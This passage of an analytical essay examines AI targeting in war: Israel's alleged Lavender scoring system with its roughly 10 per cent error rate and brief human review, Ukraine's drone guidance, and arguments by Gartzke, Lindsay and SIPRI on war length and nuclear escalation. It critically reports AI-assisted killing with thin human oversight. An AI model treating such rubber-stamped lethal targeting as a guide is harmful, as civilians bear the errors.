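Israel has used one kind of system to suggest buildings to attack and another to suggest people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine it switched on during the 2021 fighting produced 100 a day.

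The system for targeting people, called Lavender, is more controversial. Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and gave other residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Officers set the score above which a person became a target. Other software tracked these people and reported when they entered their homes, where the army often bombed them.

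According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

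The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It said its systems were only tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. No published inquiry has settled the dispute, so the figures remain allegations by people who say they worked on the targeting.

Even if the allegations are accurate, software does not explain all the deaths. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant, a claim the army also disputed. Humans would have set any such limit, but Lavender would have made it deadlier by marking many more people as junior militants.

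### Drones and shared maps in Ukraine

Ukraine has used AI mainly to help its weaker army hold off Russia's stronger one. Its Delta system places drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared digital map. A commander picks a target from the map and assigns artillery or a drone crew to attack it. A drone crew flies the drone close and selects the target on a screen. On some models, software then keeps the drone on course if Russian jamming cuts the radio link.

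AI seems to make the most difference in this last step. In a CSIS report on Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that self-steering raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. Those figures don't come from a controlled trial, and success depends on the weather, jamming and the type of target.

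The human role also differs from that in Iran or Gaza. A drone pilot sees the target moments before the attack, whereas the planners of the Minab strike relied on a database entry that was years out of date. But once the drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists Ukraine, Russia, China and Britain among the countries that already use AI in targeting, so AI is no longer an advantage that only one side in a war will have. The paper says the Iran campaign was new mainly in its scale and pace.

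### Whether efficient targeting shortens wars

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that machines which replace soldiers will make wars more frequent, longer and less decisive. People have long hoped that better weapons would instead make wars short or rare. Gartzke recalls the inventor of the Gatling gun, a physician horrified by the American Civil War, and the British politician Richard Cobden, who expected industrial warfare to quickly exhaust or sober its participants.

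He argues that fighting reveals a government's resolve only if the expected losses would deter a less determined one. Suppose a determined government would accept losses of 40 to win a dispute and a reluctant one would accept only 10. If a campaign with soldiers means losses of 20, only the determined government will fight, so the enemy learns which kind it faces and has reason to make concessions. If machines cut the losses to 5, both kinds will fight, so the enemy cannot tell which it faces and may hold out instead of conceding.

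Destroying machines doesn't settle much either, because the loser of a battle between robots can refuse to give in and build more of them. Gartzke therefore expects both sides to try to inflict more painful losses, including by attacking civilians. A weaker side that has no enemy soldiers to shoot at has a particular reason to do this. He points to Somalia, where 18 American deaths in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw troops that the Somali militias could not have defeated.

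The Iran war fits the prediction that efficient attacks will not decide a war. Attacks on more than 13,000 targets in 38 days did not produce a lasting settlement. In October the United States was still considering further strikes, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* in Common Dreams, a left-wing American outlet opposed to the war. Israel fought in Gaza for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, and by then the war in Ukraine had lasted more than three and a half years.

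These cases count against the claim that fast targeting reliably shortens wars, but they don't prove that it lengthens them. Nobody knows how long the same wars would have lasted with slower targeting. Long wars also give armies more time and reason to adopt AI, so long wars and AI use would appear together even if AI had no effect on length.

Another reason Ukraine is a poor test of Gartzke's theory is that drones have not removed soldiers from the battlefield there. Both armies have suffered enormous losses, which should have revealed a lot about each side's resolve, yet the war went on. His theory fits American air campaigns better, because they expose few Americans to danger.

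### Expecting an easy victory

When states lose less by fighting, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows. Gartzke adds that war also becomes more likely for a domestic reason, since leaders who risk few of their own soldiers need less public support before they attack.

Leaders can underestimate a war without AI. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when both sides are optimistic about the outcome. In August 1914 the German emperor reportedly told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. In 2022 Russia's leaders expected to take Kyiv within days. Targeting software could strengthen this optimism by giving leaders accurate and impressive figures for how many targets they can destroy, but no estimate of what the enemy will do next.

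The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials planning for Iran had to identify strikes that would paralyse its armed forces before they could respond. Iran responded within hours. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an unpublished US Army report that calls the attacks on American bases the most intense sustained air assault on US forces since the Second World War. The day after those attacks began, a drone killed six American reservists at a command post in Kuwait. Soldiers there said they had seen prewar intelligence showing that the post was on an Iranian target list.

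The first strikes did not achieve what planners wanted, but that doesn't mean AI persuaded the president to order them. No public evidence shows what he was told about Maven or whether he would have held back without it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with far less capable software. To test the claim properly, historians would need to see the advice that leaders received before they chose war.

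AI can also make states less willing to start wars. If cheap drones increase an attacker's losses, as they have in Ukraine, a government planning an invasion has more reason to hesitate. Gartzke allows for something like this, since he expects automation to change where conflict happens as well as increase it. Weaker states may concede some disputes without fighting, while stronger states may use force in places they would previously have ignored.

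### Stable data and agreed goals

The difference between hitting targets and winning wars is close to the centre of the political scientist Jon Lindsay's argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which includes filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in a photograph. It can't supply judgement, which is about what the user wants and how much each outcome matters. For example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

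Lindsay argues that data and judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Businesses can provide both because they work within institutions. A ride-hailing company, for example, has standard maps, records of millions of trips, enforceable contracts and a clear idea of what counts as a successful journey. War disrupts these conditions because major wars are rare, the enemy changes its behaviour to defeat whatever worked last time, and even allied commanders can disagree about their aims.

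Lindsay compares war with eight conditions, set out by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, under which machine learning tends to work. He thinks war easily meets only one, a tolerance for error, and not always that one. Another is that the thing the machine has learned must not change quickly, a condition that is harder to meet if AI speeds up war.

He finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Programmers normally make military software reliable by fixing it while it is in use, and were sometimes flown out to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

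Lindsay expects military AI to do well on stable, well-defined problems, especially in logistics, administration and intelligence. Maven has cut much of the work of preparing targets to minutes, which weakens his joke that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. But it did so with the help of institutions that took years to build. Former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with clearances at Central Command, and the company's staff keep the software running inside secure networks.

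Minab fits his argument about data, because having an organisation that would move an analyst's note from one database to another mattered more than giving the software a better model of what a school looks like. The wider campaign fits his argument about judgement. A program can rank 1,000 targets by their importance to Iran's navy, but someone has to decide what destroying that navy should make Iran's leaders do.

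Because AI needs orderly conditions, Lindsay expects armies to use it most in limited conflicts where supply lines, communications and rules remain fairly stable. Such conflicts can last for years, adding to armies' administrative work and civilians' suffering. Gartzke similarly forecasts long, indecisive wars, but he bases this on the cost of fighting rather than the conditions AI needs.

### How a conventional war could spread

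The Iran war spread to American bases in other countries within hours. AI may have contributed by making the opening attack so large, but Iran had its own reasons to hit those bases and had apparently chosen targets beforehand. Iran might have done the same after a smaller attack planned without AI.

A small war can also draw in a great power through its alliances, or because a strike kills its citizens. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade caused a serious crisis between the United States and China even though neither wanted to fight the other. If there are five small wars in a decade, each with a 1 in 100 chance of bringing two great powers into direct combat, the chance of at least one such clash is about 5 per cent. If cheaper fighting doubles the number of small wars, that chance rises to almost 10 per cent, unless each war becomes less likely to spread.

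In the SIPRI study, Chernavskikh and Palayer describe two ways in which AI outside the nuclear forces could contribute to nuclear war. One is through decision-support systems, which may describe the situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Even a system that only describes the situation can push a leader towards escalation through its wording or the information it displays. They note that AI is good at puzzles, such as where a missile will land, and much worse at mysteries, such as whether a rival intends to back down. A leader may see the answers to both on the same display and trust them equally.

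The danger varies by country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a false impression could do damage quickly. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them longer to discover a mistake. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think it helps to require several people to approve each critical step. Judging by Minab, however, several layers of review offer little protection if everyone in them relies on the same outdated entry.

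The other route is a rival's fear of losing its nuclear forces. An army can threaten those forces without meaning to, because many conventional and nuclear systems are entangled. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A cyberattack meant to blind an army could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

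Targeting software could make such a mistake more likely if it ranks targets only by their conventional military value. Suppose a program ranks enemy launchers by how much damage they are doing to friendly troops. An Iskander battery would come near the top of the list, and the score would not reflect the chance that Moscow would see the battery's destruction as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. A commander could add a penalty for nuclear-capable targets or remove them from the list, but the army would need to know which launchers had a nuclear role, and Russia has good reason to hide that.
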